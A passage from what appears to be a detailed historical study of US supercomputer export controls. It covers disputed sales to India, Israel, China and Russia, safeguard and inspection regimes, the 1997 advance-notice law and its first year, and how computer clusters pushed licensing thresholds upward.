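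The earlier dispute over the XMP-24 is a more plausible cause. Siddhartha dated the efforts of C-DAC, the Bhabha centre and the defence researchers to 1989 and after, when Washington had already refused India the larger machine. But he also recorded that the aerospace laboratory had a working parallel computer, the first Flosolver, in 1986, before the United States had refused India anything. Negotiations were already going badly that year, so frustration may have played some part even then. China also began developing its Galaxy-II supercomputer in 1986, and cheap processors made parallel computers attractive to anyone with skilled engineers.

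The restrictions on use probably mattered more than the refusals to sell. Martin and Raghuram attributed the machines at the Bhabha centre and the defence laboratory to the American ban on using the Cray for space and nuclear research. Because the safeguards excluded those scientists, they would have needed another computer even if India had received the XMP-24. An effective safeguard plan therefore gave the excluded users a reason to build their own computers, which the United States could not inspect.

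Cray, C-DAC and Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project all had reasons to say that American policy led India to build the Param supercomputer. Cray wanted fewer controls, C-DAC wanted protection from imports, and Milhollin wanted to show that the denial of exports had hurt India. Most likely, parallel computing would have reached India anyway, and the dispute with Washington brought the work there more money and political support.

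Siddhartha argued that each Indian advance in nuclear and space technology had led suppliers to tighten their controls, but that supercomputers were an exception. C-DAC showed the Param in Washington in November 1994, and the United States eased its controls on India in October 1995. He summed this up with a maxim of the missile engineer Kalam, "Strength respects strength". The Stanford study behind the 1995 decision does not support his view, because its lower bound came from Western machines, not from the Param.

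Ahmed and Mazumdar expected Congress's tightening of the rules in late 1997 to help the Indian manufacturer C-DAC again by increasing sales of its new machines. They also thought it would delay the replacement of the weather Cray, for which Silicon Graphics and IBM were competing, according to Business Standard. The Param line has continued, and in September 2024 Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated the PARAM Rudra supercomputers for use in Pune, Delhi and Kolkata, the Deccan Herald reported.

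### Israel's universities

In 1989 officials refused Cray a licence to sell a supercomputer to the Technion, Israel's technical university in Haifa. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, they did so because of the university's research on missiles able to carry nuclear warheads. A 1987 study for the Pentagon had found that the Technion was helping to design a re-entry vehicle, the part of a missile that protects the warhead on its way down. The study also reported that scientists at the Soreq nuclear laboratory, some of them from the Hebrew University, were working on the kind of codes needed for hydrogen bombs, but that Israel could not yet carry out the calculations. An article in The Washington Post argued that an American supercomputer would give Israel that ability.

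Five years later the United States approved nine computers for Israeli universities. The two fastest, a Cray rated at 5,225 MTOPS and an IBM rated at 6,796, were for Tel Aviv University. The Cray would serve a network linking the country's main universities, including the Technion. The other seven, rated at 1,071 to 1,421 MTOPS, were for individual institutions, and one went to the Technion. They fell below the supercomputer threshold of 1,500 MTOPS, so the standard safeguards would not automatically have applied to them.

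The Defense and Energy departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency voted against the Cray at working level, while Commerce and State supported it. When the case went to a more senior committee, the Energy Department switched to accepting the Cray and opposing the smaller machines. It reasoned that scientists who wanted to work on nuclear weapons would be less likely to be discovered if they used a computer in their own building. The National Security Council made the final decision, allowing the Cray in November 1994.

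The Energy Department's reasoning conflicts with the MTOPS system, which treated faster machines as more dangerous. A smaller, unmonitored computer can be more useful to a weapons designer than a large one shared with hundreds of colleagues. Cray similarly argued that the need for secrecy would stop anyone from putting weapons data on an open network.

Under the security plan, Cray's staff could visit the computer at any time and technical committees would oversee Israel's promise not to misuse it. The company admitted that it would not watch the machine constantly and could not disable it after a diversion. A Cray spokesman said that if somebody ran a large and suspicious calculation, the US government would know about it and could ask Israel for a copy.

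An American official who had opposed the sale called the conditions "just a fig leaf". He thought that safeguards could not work when so many people could log on, and that skilled scientists would defeat them. He added that the plan let Israeli engineers design aircraft on the machine, and that even an expert would struggle to tell the airflow around an aircraft from the airflow around a missile well enough to support a diplomatic protest. India's weather centre could turn engineers away because its licence did not cover aircraft work, but inspectors in Israel would have had to judge each calculation.

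The spokesman's assurance also depended on someone in the government reading the records. *Concerns Over High Performance Computer Exporters' Ability to Review End-Users*, a chapter of the House Select Committee's report, reports that Commerce Department officials told GAO in 1998 that they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. The officials also said that they had made no short-notice visits, were not monitoring any high-performance computers remotely, and considered exporters ultimately responsible for making buyers comply with safeguard plans. If that was already the practice in 1994, the government would not have learned of a suspicious calculation in Tel Aviv unless Cray had chosen to report it.

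### The site that inspectors could not enter

In 1995 Cray applied to export a 2,625-MTOPS computer to Israel's Ministry of Defense for use at a secret military site. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, American sources said the computer was for the intelligence services, and a Cray official said they would use it to make and break codes. The Pentagon was paying for it. In October experts from five agencies voted against the sale. They feared that Israel might use the computer to design nuclear weapons or missiles, and nobody could check because the site was closed to Americans.

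Officials reversed the decision within about three months. The new export policy was now in place, and according to the Wisconsin Project, it no longer required a security plan for computers below 7,000 MTOPS. This removed the reason for refusal. As a military buyer in a Tier 3 country, the ministry would still have needed an individual licence for a machine above 2,000 MTOPS, but officials could now grant one without having any way to inspect the machine.

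Neither the site nor the computer had changed. The new threshold was based on how easily buyers could obtain such machines. That is a reasonable way to decide which sales need a license, but a poor way to decide whether to inspect a licensed sale, because a buyer's secrecy matters just as much after a model becomes common. The decision is easier to defend if the Cray official was right about the codebreaking, because Washington was helping to pay for it. But the officials who voted no already knew who the buyer was and still did not trust the stated use.

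These accounts come from a campaigning organisation with sources inside the government, and officials who had lost an argument were more likely to talk to it. The basic sequence of events is credible because the accounts give specific speeds, dates and votes, and Cray's representatives confirmed parts of it.

Israel's Ministry of Defense soon asked to upgrade a Digital computer from 1,335 to 2,596 MTOPS and use it at the secret site. Senior officials had approved the original sale in May 1995 over the experts' objections. The universities also asked to raise their Cray from 5,225 to 10,425 MTOPS and move it from Tel Aviv to Ben Gurion University. Both applications were still pending in May 1996. They show how a government could accept a modest machine first and ask for more once it had become more awkward to refuse.

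### China's weather service

A dispute over missiles complicated Cray's proposed sale to the State Meteorological Administration, China's weather service. The United States had frozen sales of fast computers to China in 1991, after Beijing sold missile launchers to Pakistan. *China Computer Sale Causes Split* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) reported that by late 1992 the State and Commerce departments supported the Cray sale and the Pentagon opposed it. Senator Jesse Helms objected that the computer would reach 958 million calculations per second, when no Western country had sold China one faster than 70 million. Cray answered that China would still have only about a twentieth of the computing power of advanced nations. The European weather centre's machine ran at 16 billion calculations per second.

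The administration's critics suspected that trade drove the decision. Asked why the State Department favoured the sale, one official quoted Bill Clinton's campaign slogan about the economy. Cray pointed out that severe weather killed people in China, and its spokesman promised "a highly secured system" that could be used only for forecasting. A general-purpose computer cannot be restricted to forecasting by its design, so any such security depended on the people and procedures around it.

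President Bush cleared the sale five days before he left office in January 1993, over the objections of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to Time's *A Chinese Puzzle for Clinton*. The magazine identified the computer as Cray's M92 and gave its speed as 650 million calculations per second. The higher figure of 958 million may be its CTP rating, which counted more kinds of operation. A new dispute over missile sales to Pakistan then delayed the sale until November, when President Clinton decided to allow it before meeting President Jiang Zemin in Seattle. Reports of the price vary from $2 million in 1992 to $8 million (Whitaker (1993), in *US lifts ban on sale of computer*) or $10 million a year later.

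The terms were equally unclear. The Los Angeles Times' *Executives Press Clinton to Smooth U.S.-China Ties* quoted a White House official who promised an "unprecedented security regime" with continuous monitoring but would not say how the monitoring would work. Either resident company staff or a remote electronic link would have fitted that promise, and officials later listed both among the 1996 conditions. China had accepted monitoring in principle, but Japan and several European governments still had to agree to the sale.

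#### Weapons scientists at the weather centre

The use of the weather service's own computer soon showed why officials were worried. *The Galaxy-II Computer and Nuclear-Related Research*, an August 1994 report by the CIA's Office of Scientific and Weapons Research, reported that Chinese nuclear weapons scientists had been working on the Galaxy-II at the national weather centre in Beijing. The machine was Chinese-built, not a Cray. Analysts estimated its rating at 400 to 500 MTOPS, about the level of a Western workstation that cost less than $100,000.

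They thought it most likely that the scientists were testing their programs before their own institute received a Galaxy-II that November. American weapons designers often did the same with new computers. Real design work was possible but less likely, because the weather centre was fairly open and other researchers, including foreigners, might notice. Forecasting used the Galaxy for at least four to six hours a day. Unless other civilian users filled the remaining hours, the scientists had plenty of time on it.

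The analysts also judged that a Cray at the centre would help the scientists considerably more than the Galaxy-II, and that safeguards "could detect but not prevent" its misuse. A log or an alert employee could reveal a forbidden calculation, but by then the scientists might have the answer. Weapons researchers had been able to get time on the weather service's computer, whether by invitation or by order, which undermines the assumption that a weather service is a safe customer because of what it does. However, the report treats the scientists' use of the Cray as hypothetical and is not evidence that China broke the terms of that sale.

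#### Reading the logs

The fullest account of monitoring at the weather service is about later IBM machines. Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM employee who tuned the service's forecasting programs, told The Next Platform, a technology publication, that the export licence required an American citizen to check the logs. He took on this role, which he called "supercomputer policeman". Every three months he sorted the jobs by user and application, compiled statistics and wrote a report, which IBM's Washington office passed to the government. American embassy officials and people from the Defense Department sometimes visited him.

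The logs listed the name of each program and how long it ran. Christidis said nobody would name a file after a nuclear explosion, so he had to look at the pattern of use. He never saw anything suspicious. The article gets several computer speeds wrong, but his description of the routine is specific and first-hand. He was unusually well placed to inspect the machine because he knew the weather programs well enough to notice a job that did not behave like one, but he also worked for the company that wanted to keep selling to this customer.

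Hong Kong's weather observatory received a Cray SV1 under stricter physical controls, around the time the Select Committee's findings became public. Tech Monitor reported that the computer sat behind a glass wall under 24-hour camera surveillance, and that only a handful of cleared officers could use it. "I can see it, but not touch it," said Chan Chik-cheung, a senior forecasting officer who was not cleared. He accepted the reasoning that a machine able to model the atmosphere could also model a nuclear bomb. The cameras recorded who entered the room, but someone would still have had to read the logs to find out what the cleared officers were running, as Christidis did in Beijing, up to three months after the event.

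## Unlicensed sales, advance notice and inspections after delivery

The safeguards at the weather centres in Delhi and Beijing began with a licence application, which gave officials a chance to ask who the buyer was. The January 1996 rule removed that step for sales of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS computers to civilian buyers in Tier 3. If a company judged its customer to be civilian, it could ship the computer under a general licence without notifying the US government beforehand.

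### What exporters knew about their customers

The Bureau of Export Administration had barred unlicensed sales to military and weapons-related users as well as for such uses, so a nuclear weapons laboratory could not buy a computer without a license even just to study river pollution.

Companies often lacked the knowledge to apply this test. The Commerce Department gave them a guide to warning signs and urged them to call if they had doubts about a buyer. Diamond reported in *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* (summer 1997) that until June of that year the department had publicly named only two barred buyers, Ben-Gurion University in Israel and Bharat Electronics in India. William Reinsch, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told senators that publishing more names could compromise intelligence sources. He also said that companies had generally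 not had much difficulty recognising military buyers. On 30 June the department named 13 organisations in China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia.

However, some people in government and industry told GAO for its 1998 report that computer companies lacked the information to separate military from civilian buyers in some Tier 3 countries, particularly China. This was probably true of Chinese institutes that worked for both military and civilian customers, though Reinsch was probably right about the best-known Russian laboratories.

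One such case was the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China's main scientific research body. Silicon Graphics sold it a computer without a licence in the spring of 1996. In *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer*, the Wisconsin Project objected that the academy helped develop long-range missiles. But an exporter could have seen the academy as a civilian customer, since many of its institutes did basic research. Federal agencies investigated the sale, but the sale does not appear among the charges the Commerce Department later brought against the company.

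Sales through dealers were even harder to check. Officials at one company told GAO that they sold computers to foreign firms, which resold them to buyers the company could not identify. Another company gave "resale" as the end use of several machines. But a third required its dealers by contract to identify the final customer and obtain a statement of use.

### Two Russian weapons laboratories

In early 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, revealed that his ministry had acquired five American supercomputers, four from Silicon Graphics and one from IBM. The ministry wanted them to help keep its nuclear weapons safe and reliable without test explosions. Diamond gave the machines' speeds as 4,400 and 10,000 MTOPS. If the higher figure is right, the seller of that machine would have needed a licence even for a civilian customer.

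The Bureau of Export Administration (2001) charged that Silicon Graphics made its main shipment around 22 September 1996 and shipped memory upgrades the following January. The buyer was the All-Russian Institute for Technical Physics, better known as Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main centres for designing nuclear warheads. Silicon Graphics (1997) said the institute had promised to use the computers to model radioactive pollution, the atmosphere and the safety of nuclear power plants, so the company believed it did not need a licence. But the institute was a barred buyer, so the sale was illegal even if the institute kept those promises.

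Silicon Graphics also said it had not known that Chelyabinsk was a nuclear site. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* pointed out that the Commerce Department had listed it in a 1995 guide for exporters, with "development of nuclear weapons" as its product line and no civilian line. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Rein In Technology Exports*, two competitors, Hewlett-Packard and IBM, had applied for licences to sell similar machines to the same scientists at about the same time, and the White House had rejected the applications. Officials therefore knew what these scientists were trying to buy, but they did not review the Silicon Graphics sale because the company had not applied for a licence.

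IBM's case involved deliberate deception. In early 1995 its Moscow subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, began negotiating with agents for Arzamas-16, the Russian counterpart of Los Alamos. The Commerce Department refused the subsidiary's request for a licence. According to *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998), the subsidiary then hid the sales through a series of transactions in the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and Russia, and told IBM headquarters that the computers were for oil field research. A Russian employee of IBM installed at least 16 of the 17 computers at the laboratory.

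The minister had mentioned only one IBM machine, so American officials learned the full number from the investigation. On 31 July 1998 the subsidiary pleaded guilty and agreed to pay the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million, plus $171,000 in civil penalties. The total was about four times the $2.1 million the subsidiary had earned from the sales. Prosecutors said the parent company had done nothing wrong. Russian officials maintained that they had acquired the computers legally and declined to return them, although an embassy spokesman said they were willing to discuss it.

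In January 2003, more than six years after its shipment, Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty to two felony charges and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced. It also paid $182,000 to settle civil charges over the Russian sales and unlicensed exports of processors to Israel's Ministry of Defense. The bureau imposed a three-year ban on the company's exports to Russia but suspended it on condition of good behaviour. During those three years the company also needed permission to repair computers for any military or nuclear customer in Russia. That restriction may have mattered more to Chelyabinsk-70 than the fine did, since it could leave the machines without service.

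### The Sun computer at Changsha

In February 1997 Sun Microsystems sent a server rated at about 2,700 MTOPS to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology in China. The institute was a military establishment with specialised courses in missile and rocket development, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports and Failure to Comply* (2003).

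The sale went through a reseller in Hong Kong. According to charges published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which Sun later settled, Sun's freight agent named the reseller's Hong Kong warehouse as the final recipient. Hong Kong was in Tier 2, where a computer of that speed did not need an individual licence, so the false address also avoided the question of whether the customer was military. When investigators demanded the records in July 1997, a Sun employee changed the stated end use on a compliance letter from "Education Only" to "Electricity City", and Sun submitted the altered letter. The original entry was close to the truth, since Changsha was a teaching institution, but it did not specify what was taught there.

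Secretary of State Madeleine Albright complained to China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen. According to *China Denies Military Use of Supercomputers* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1997), a Chinese spokesman on 3 July called press reports of military diversion a "fabrication" and said China had bought American computers for weather forecasting, earthquake work and other research. China nevertheless agreed to send the machine back. The South China Morning Post's *China to return US computer* carried a report that the Changsha institute had bought the machine and passed it illegally to a second institution. The American charges instead treat the institute itself as the military buyer.

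Reinsch said the case showed that "the system works", because existing safeguards had detected the diversion. The Washington Examiner's *Guess Who's Misusing a Computer?* replied that officials had discovered it only after congressional committees asked them to investigate. The critics had the stronger argument, since China did not allow American inspectors to visit computers in 1997, so the US government had no routine way to find a diverted machine.

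In December 2003 Sun and two of its subsidiaries agreed to pay a total of $291,000, and the Hong Kong reseller paid $22,000. The settlement also covered breaches of licence conditions and two servers that went to the Egyptian army. The sums were small for large companies, partly because the law capped civil penalties for most of the violations at $11,000 each.

### What Congress changed

In April 1997 the Wisconsin Project urged a House subcommittee to require a licence for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS bound for Tier 3. Floyd Spence and Ron Dellums, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House National Security Committee, sponsored an amendment to the annual defence bill to require government approval before such sales. The House passed it on 19 June by 332 votes to 88. The Senate rejected a similar proposal and voted 72 to 17 to keep the 1996 system and have GAO study it.

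Computer companies and the Clinton administration lobbied against the amendment. The Wisconsin Project reported that Vice President Al Gore, National Security Adviser Samuel Berger and the White House budget director contacted members of Congress. Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to require advance notice instead of a licence for every sale. President Clinton had twice threatened a veto but signed the bill on 18 November 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened*.

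The act made three main changes for computers above 2,000 MTOPS going to Tier 3:

- **Notice.** The exporter had to tell the Commerce Department before shipping. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of the five objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. If none did, it could ship.
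- **Visits.** The Commerce Department had to carry out a post-shipment verification of every such computer exported from the day of signing, whether or not it had needed a licence. Each year the department had to report the results to Congress and explain every visit it had not made.
- **Waiting periods.** The president could change the speed that triggered a notice, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report on foreign availability, possible military uses and the effect on national security. Removing a country from Tier 3 took 120 days. He could not remove China or Russia at all, or India, Israel and Pakistan while they stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

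The administration had wanted a waiting period of 30 to 60 days rather than 180. For a computer that stayed on the market for about 18 months, 180 days was a third of that time. The president first used the procedure in July 1999, when he sent Congress a report on raising the notice threshold to 6,500 MTOPS. GAO found that the report did not fully satisfy the act's requirements. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999) set the new threshold to take effect about 180 days after the report.

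The president could not similarly change the threshold for visits, which stayed at 2,000 MTOPS however fast ordinary computers became. Reinsch complained that inspectors would have to keep visiting such machines "in perpetuity". This was the least defensible part of the act, because everybody involved expected computers to get faster.

#### How the notice worked

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998) brought the advance notice requirement into effect on 3 February 1998. Exporters gave notice by filling in the ordinary licence application form, which took an estimated 52.5 minutes, and marking it "Other". Reviewing agencies had nine days to respond after receiving it. They could not pause the deadline to ask for more information or check the buyer, as they could in ordinary licensing, so an agency with doubts had to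 object or let the sale go ahead. If nobody objected, the exporter could ship on the eleventh day.

The exporter remained responsible for knowing its customer. A company that knew its buyer did military or weapons work could not use the notice and had to apply for a licence. The agencies' lack of objection did not protect a company that knew of a forbidden use. The notice requirement also applied to parts that the exporter knew would raise an older machine above 2,000 MTOPS. Within 30 days of shipping, the exporter had to report the customer's name, address and contact person, and the model or serial numbers, so that inspectors would know where to go and what to look for.

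This procedure would very probably have stopped the sale to Chelyabinsk-70, because Silicon Graphics would have had to name the institute to officials who had refused the same scientists before. It would have done much less to prevent the sales involving IBM's Moscow subsidiary and the Changsha server, where the sellers concealed the customer. The agencies could have missed a false name on a notice, just as customs had missed one on a shipping document. Only a visit could then have revealed that the machine was somewhere else.

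Companies also sometimes failed to send notices. The bureau charged Silicon Graphics with shipping a computer to China in October 1998 without one, and with sending two more from its Swiss factory to the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The act covered such "reexports" of American goods from third countries, but foreign governments told GAO that they did not enforce American rules on unlicensed machines.

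### The first year of notices

According to GAO, the agencies reviewed 938 proposed exports between 3 February 1998 and 19 March 1999. They let 828 go ahead without a licence and objected to 101. The other nine were incomplete or should have been submitted as licence applications.

Before the act passed, Berger had warned of a "bureaucratic logjam". The Wisconsin Project dismissed this, citing Reinsch's own testimony that companies were exporting only about two affected computers a week. In practice, about 16 notices arrived each week, so Berger was closer on the volume. A backlog could not delay exporters, because the ten-day review period kept running, but hurried reviewers might miss something.

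The table combines GAO's figures for notices and visits, which cover slightly different periods. The visit figures are for computers exported between 18 November 1997 and 17 November 1998.

| Destination | Notices | Objections | Computers exported | Computers visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 503 | 59 | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 95 | 10 | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 94 | 3 | 33 | 21 |
| India | 39 | 21 | 29 | 20 |
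| United Arab Emirates | 29 | 0 | 20 | 11 |
| Egypt | 19 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Others | 159 | 7 | 24 | 7 |
| Total | 938 | 101 | 390 | 104 |

The arms control agency joined in 59 objections and the Defense Department in 55. The State Department raised 14, Commerce 3 and Energy none. Of the arms control agency's objections, 29 concerned Chinese telecommunications organisations, which its officials believed had close ties to the military. They feared that the computers would improve military command and control, whereas the affair had started with nuclear concerns.

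The high rate of objections to sales to India mostly reflected the sanctions that President Clinton imposed after the nuclear tests of May 1998. The State Department also objected to two sales to Chinese public security bodies on human rights grounds. Commerce disputed State's right to do so, since the White House guidance referred only to diversion to military and weapons-related users.

Each objection turned the notice into a licence application. Officials approved 16 of the 101, denied 6, and returned the other 79 to the exporters without a decision, which in effect blocked the sales. Some exporters had not supplied further information within 30 days, and some customers had cancelled or changed their orders. In some cases, the exporter instead sold the customer a computer rated below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no licence. A buyer whom officials suspected of military work could therefore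 still get a slightly slower American machine. All 16 approvals carried the same three conditions: no resale without permission, a safeguard plan, and a check by the exporter that the machine had arrived and been installed. Without the notice, those 16 buyers would not have had to sign a plan.

GAO considered the system a success because the agencies had objected to nine sales to buyers who had earlier received computers without a licence. Commerce replied that the nine were only 2.61 per cent of the earlier unlicensed exports. Four of the nine were Indian buyers affected by the new sanctions, so their cases are weak evidence of whether exporters had originally misjudged them. The other five, four in China and one in Israel, are better evidence that the government knew things the sellers did not, but they are few, and an objection recorded only a suspicion.

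### Visits after delivery

American officials seldom visited exported computers before the act. Embassy staff made 20 visits in the three years to 1997, and special teams from Washington made 19 more in 1997. Under the act, the Commerce Department verified 104 of the 390 computers exported in the first year, or about 27 per cent. Outside China it verified 103 of 199, just over half.

Some inspectors were commercial officers at American embassies, and others came from Washington, usually in pairs, for trips of two or three weeks. They recorded the computer's serial number, checked where possible whether anyone had upgraded it, and asked what it was for and who could reach it remotely. They also looked for signs that did not fit the buyer's account, such as military ownership or guards too strict for an ordinary business. If the machine had moved, they were supposed to get its new address.

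The department reported that all 104 results were favourable, meaning that inspectors had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with its licence or exception. But the total could leave out checks that uncovered problems. Another check revealed that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user, and the department opened an investigation and did not count that check as complete.

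GAO did not name the country in that case. It was probably Egypt, because Sun later settled charges that it had sent two servers of 2,475 MTOPS through its Egyptian distributor to a military buyer. The charging letter dates the export to March 1998, while the department's later announcement dates it to December 1997. Both dates fall after the act, so these computers were subject to a visit. If they were the same two machines, the visits uncovered, within a year or so, a diversion that the seller had known about and not reported.

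#### Location and use

A visit works well for checking a computer's location because the machine is large and has a serial number. An inspector without special training can see if it is missing or if an army unit is using it. The possibility of a visit also gives the buyer a reason not to move it.

Checking how a computer is used is much harder. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO in 1998 that it is easy to hide what a computer is doing. They doubted that the visiting officials could tell, partly because those officials had no training in computers. An operator can stop a weapons calculation before the visitors arrive, run a weather model while they watch and resume afterwards, with no visible change to the hardware.

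Inspectors could learn more by examining the data inside the machine, but GAO noted that this would be costly and intrusive and would need experts. A month of usage records would show far more than an afternoon's visit to the computer room, as IBM's log reader in Beijing knew. The act extended visits to buyers under the general licence, but these buyers had not promised to keep such records or show them, so inspectors had little to read.

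In the Russian and Chinese cases, officials mainly wanted to know whether a computer was at the wrong institution, which a visit can show. Visits are less useful with a buyer like the Chinese weather service, because weapons scientists might also want to use its legitimate computer.

#### What China allowed

China had refused all visits, regarding them as a violation of its sovereignty. In June 1998 its foreign trade ministry reached an arrangement with the Commerce Department that allowed some visits but was not legally binding. By the time of the first annual report, American officials had visited one of the 191 computers exported to China.

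Of the other 190 computers, 105 were shipped before the arrangement, and China would not allow visits to those. Another 82 were shipped afterwards without the ministry's end-user certificate, largely because American rules did not yet require exporters to obtain one for unlicensed sales. Requests for the remaining three were pending. The Bureau of Export Administration added the certificate requirement in January 1999, for computers shipped after 11 February.

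The department thought that asking to see the older machines would be futile and a poor use of limited staff. GAO answered that the act required a visit to every one. The department had the better practical argument, since asking again would not have changed China's mind.

Britain, France and Germany did not admit American inspectors either. They carried out the checks themselves and sent Washington the results, which was acceptable between allies with similar export controls. American officials had less reason to accept the same arrangement from China, where they worried that the government itself might want the computers for weapons work.

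### What the Cox Committee and the industry concluded

The House Select Committee under Christopher Cox, which published its declassified report in May 1999, considered the June 1998 arrangement too limited to establish where American machines were and how they were being used. It recommended pressing China to accept on-site inspections without notice, and cutting back computer sales if China refused. The committee was right that an announced visit reveals little about use, but even an unannounced visit would have required an inspector who could recognise a weapons code.

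Manufacturers had opposed the new controls from the start. Reinsch agreed with them, arguing that the act would waste inspectors' time and give foreign computer companies a significant advantage. The evidence for that advantage was weak, since two of the three Japanese companies that competed worldwide told GAO they had no sales to Tier 3 countries.

Companies complained that they could not tell military buyers from civilian ones, but this also weakened their case against the notice, which let people with access to intelligence make that judgment. Companies could fairly reply that the government might have told them which buyers to avoid. Congress partly agreed, and the act also ordered the Commerce Department to set up a procedure for exporters to ask about questionable customers.

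Commerce made a more serious argument about the number of visits. It told GAO in 1999 that they were taking staff away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers grew faster and cheaper. When GAO asked for examples and analysis, the department could not name any other check it had missed or say when the visits would become impossible. Its prediction about the technology was still sound. By then the administration had decided to let even military buyers in Tier 3 have machines of up to 6,500 MTOPS without a licence, so inspectors would be confirming the locations of computers that any Chinese military institute could soon buy legally.

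Laris (1999), in *China Exploits U.S. Computer Advances*, reported that an American supercomputer costing more than $300,000 stood unused under a tarpaulin at the Institute of Geology in Beijing. The year before, the institute had replaced it with a desktop-sized Sun computer that cost $20,000 and was 562 times faster.

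## How clusters of ordinary machines pushed the thresholds up

The geologists in Beijing had replaced an American supercomputer with one small Sun machine. A buyer who needed more speed could join dozens of ordinary computers into a cluster. By 1999 the best clusters were, at least on paper, several times faster than any computer a Chinese or Russian customer could import without a licence. Exporters could sell most of the parts freely, and the rating formula did not treat computers on an ordinary network as one machine.

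A classified government study warned in 1994 that advances in computing would seriously weaken the controls by the turn of the century. In 1995, Goodman and colleagues still left clusters out of their threshold calculations because the networks of the time were too slow.

### How buyers assembled a cluster

A program for a cluster splits a problem into pieces and gives each computer one piece. As they work, the computers send one another intermediate results over the network.

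The processors were cheap because manufacturers made them for the mass market. In mid-1999 a desktop computer with Intel's Pentium III chip rated about 1,300 MTOPS, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. American rules hardly restricted such chips. According to GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999), exporters could send single processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS to civilian customers in China and Russia, and processors of any speed to civilians in some other Tier 3 countries, including Israel and Saudi Arabia. They could also ship most of the circuit boards and other parts for four- and eight-processor computers.

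Networks and software had improved quickly. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) summarises a February 2000 analysis from the Livermore weapons laboratory, which found it "dramatically easier" to build a useful parallel computer from standard networking equipment than it had been three years earlier. Joining the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. The system software that made them work together was widely available, and anyone could download the Linux operating system free. Programmers used the same methods as on most commercial parallel computers, and universities around the world taught those methods.

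The Commerce Department's technical advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, and Livermore confirmed the figure. By simple addition, that equals about 54 Pentium III desktops. At the time, a civilian buyer in a Tier 3 country needed a licence for a single computer above 7,000 MTOPS.

India had several clusters, including one at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research. Another Indian facility, on the Commerce Department's list of buyers linked to weapons proliferation, advertised its own design for clusters of workstations. Los Alamos officials told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, and that the laboratory's staff were in touch with builders working on similar technical problems.

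The Cox Committee found that Chinese users were also linking slower high-performance computers to get more speed. As McLoughlin and Fergusson recount, it recommended a law requiring that computers proposed for export be tested if buyers might use them in clusters. Such a test seems unlikely to have achieved much, since almost any computer with a network connection would have failed it.

### What clusters did badly

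A cluster works best when its computers rarely need to exchange data. Monte Carlo modelling, one of the two main kinds of weapons calculation, suits clusters well because each computer can follow its own batch of particles. Mesh calculations are harder to run on a cluster because each cell depends on its neighbours.

A storm model might give each computer a cube of air 100 cells on a side. About 6 per cent of the cube's million cells lie on its surface, and after each step the computer has to send their values to the computers handling the neighbouring cubes. If forecasters spread the same storm over 64 times as many computers to get the answer sooner, each cube is only 25 cells on a side, and 22 per cent of its cells lie on the surface. Each computer then has much less arithmetic to do but spends a larger share of its time waiting for the network. Eventually, adding more computers hardly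 speeds up the forecast.

A single parallel computer has the same problem, but less severely, because its internal links are faster. The Livermore analysts estimated that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel computers with separate memories. If that comparison is between machines with the same rating, a 70,000 MTOPS cluster could do the work of a single computer rated at about 23,000 MTOPS. That would be above the 20,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 in early 2000, but below the 28,000 MTOPS limit that followed in August.

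The 70,000 figure was only a rough guide. GAO warned that multiplying one machine's MTOPS by the number of machines was inaccurate because it ignored the time spent distributing work and exchanging results. GAO still compared the figure directly with the licensing limits. Its conclusion that clusters had overtaken the controls was probably right for problems that divide easily, but the margin was smaller than in GAO's comparison.

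Running a cluster was also harder than building one. A weapons laboratory has to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between the computers, their disks and long-term storage. Manufacturers of large computers sold software that did this automatically, but owners of home-made clusters had to do it by hand. The Livermore analysts thought the extra work would matter less in India and China, where skilled labour was plentiful and cheap.

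Members of the advisory committee and a Defense Department official told GAO that clusters might be impractical for calculations that could not be split among machines and for battlefield tasks that needed fast answers. The Defense Department was still worried about traditional supercomputers with specialised processors, which Cray, NEC and Fujitsu made. Industry experts put the market for these at about 300 a year. A government can track that many, so there was still a case for controlling them. President Clinton's August 2000 report to Congress acknowledged that a few applications still needed traditional machines but did not identify any of them.

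### Five increases in 31 months

Between August 1999 and March 2002 the government raised the licensing limit for Tier 3 five times. Before July 1999, the limits were 10,000 MTOPS for Tier 2, 7,000 for civilian buyers in Tier 3 and 2,000 for military buyers there. The dates in the table are announcement dates, and the last column gives ratings for common single processors of about the same date.

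| Announced | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit (MTOPS) | Reason given | Single processor (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military from January 2000 | Rapid change in technology; computers of 6,500 or less too widely sold to control | About 1,300 |
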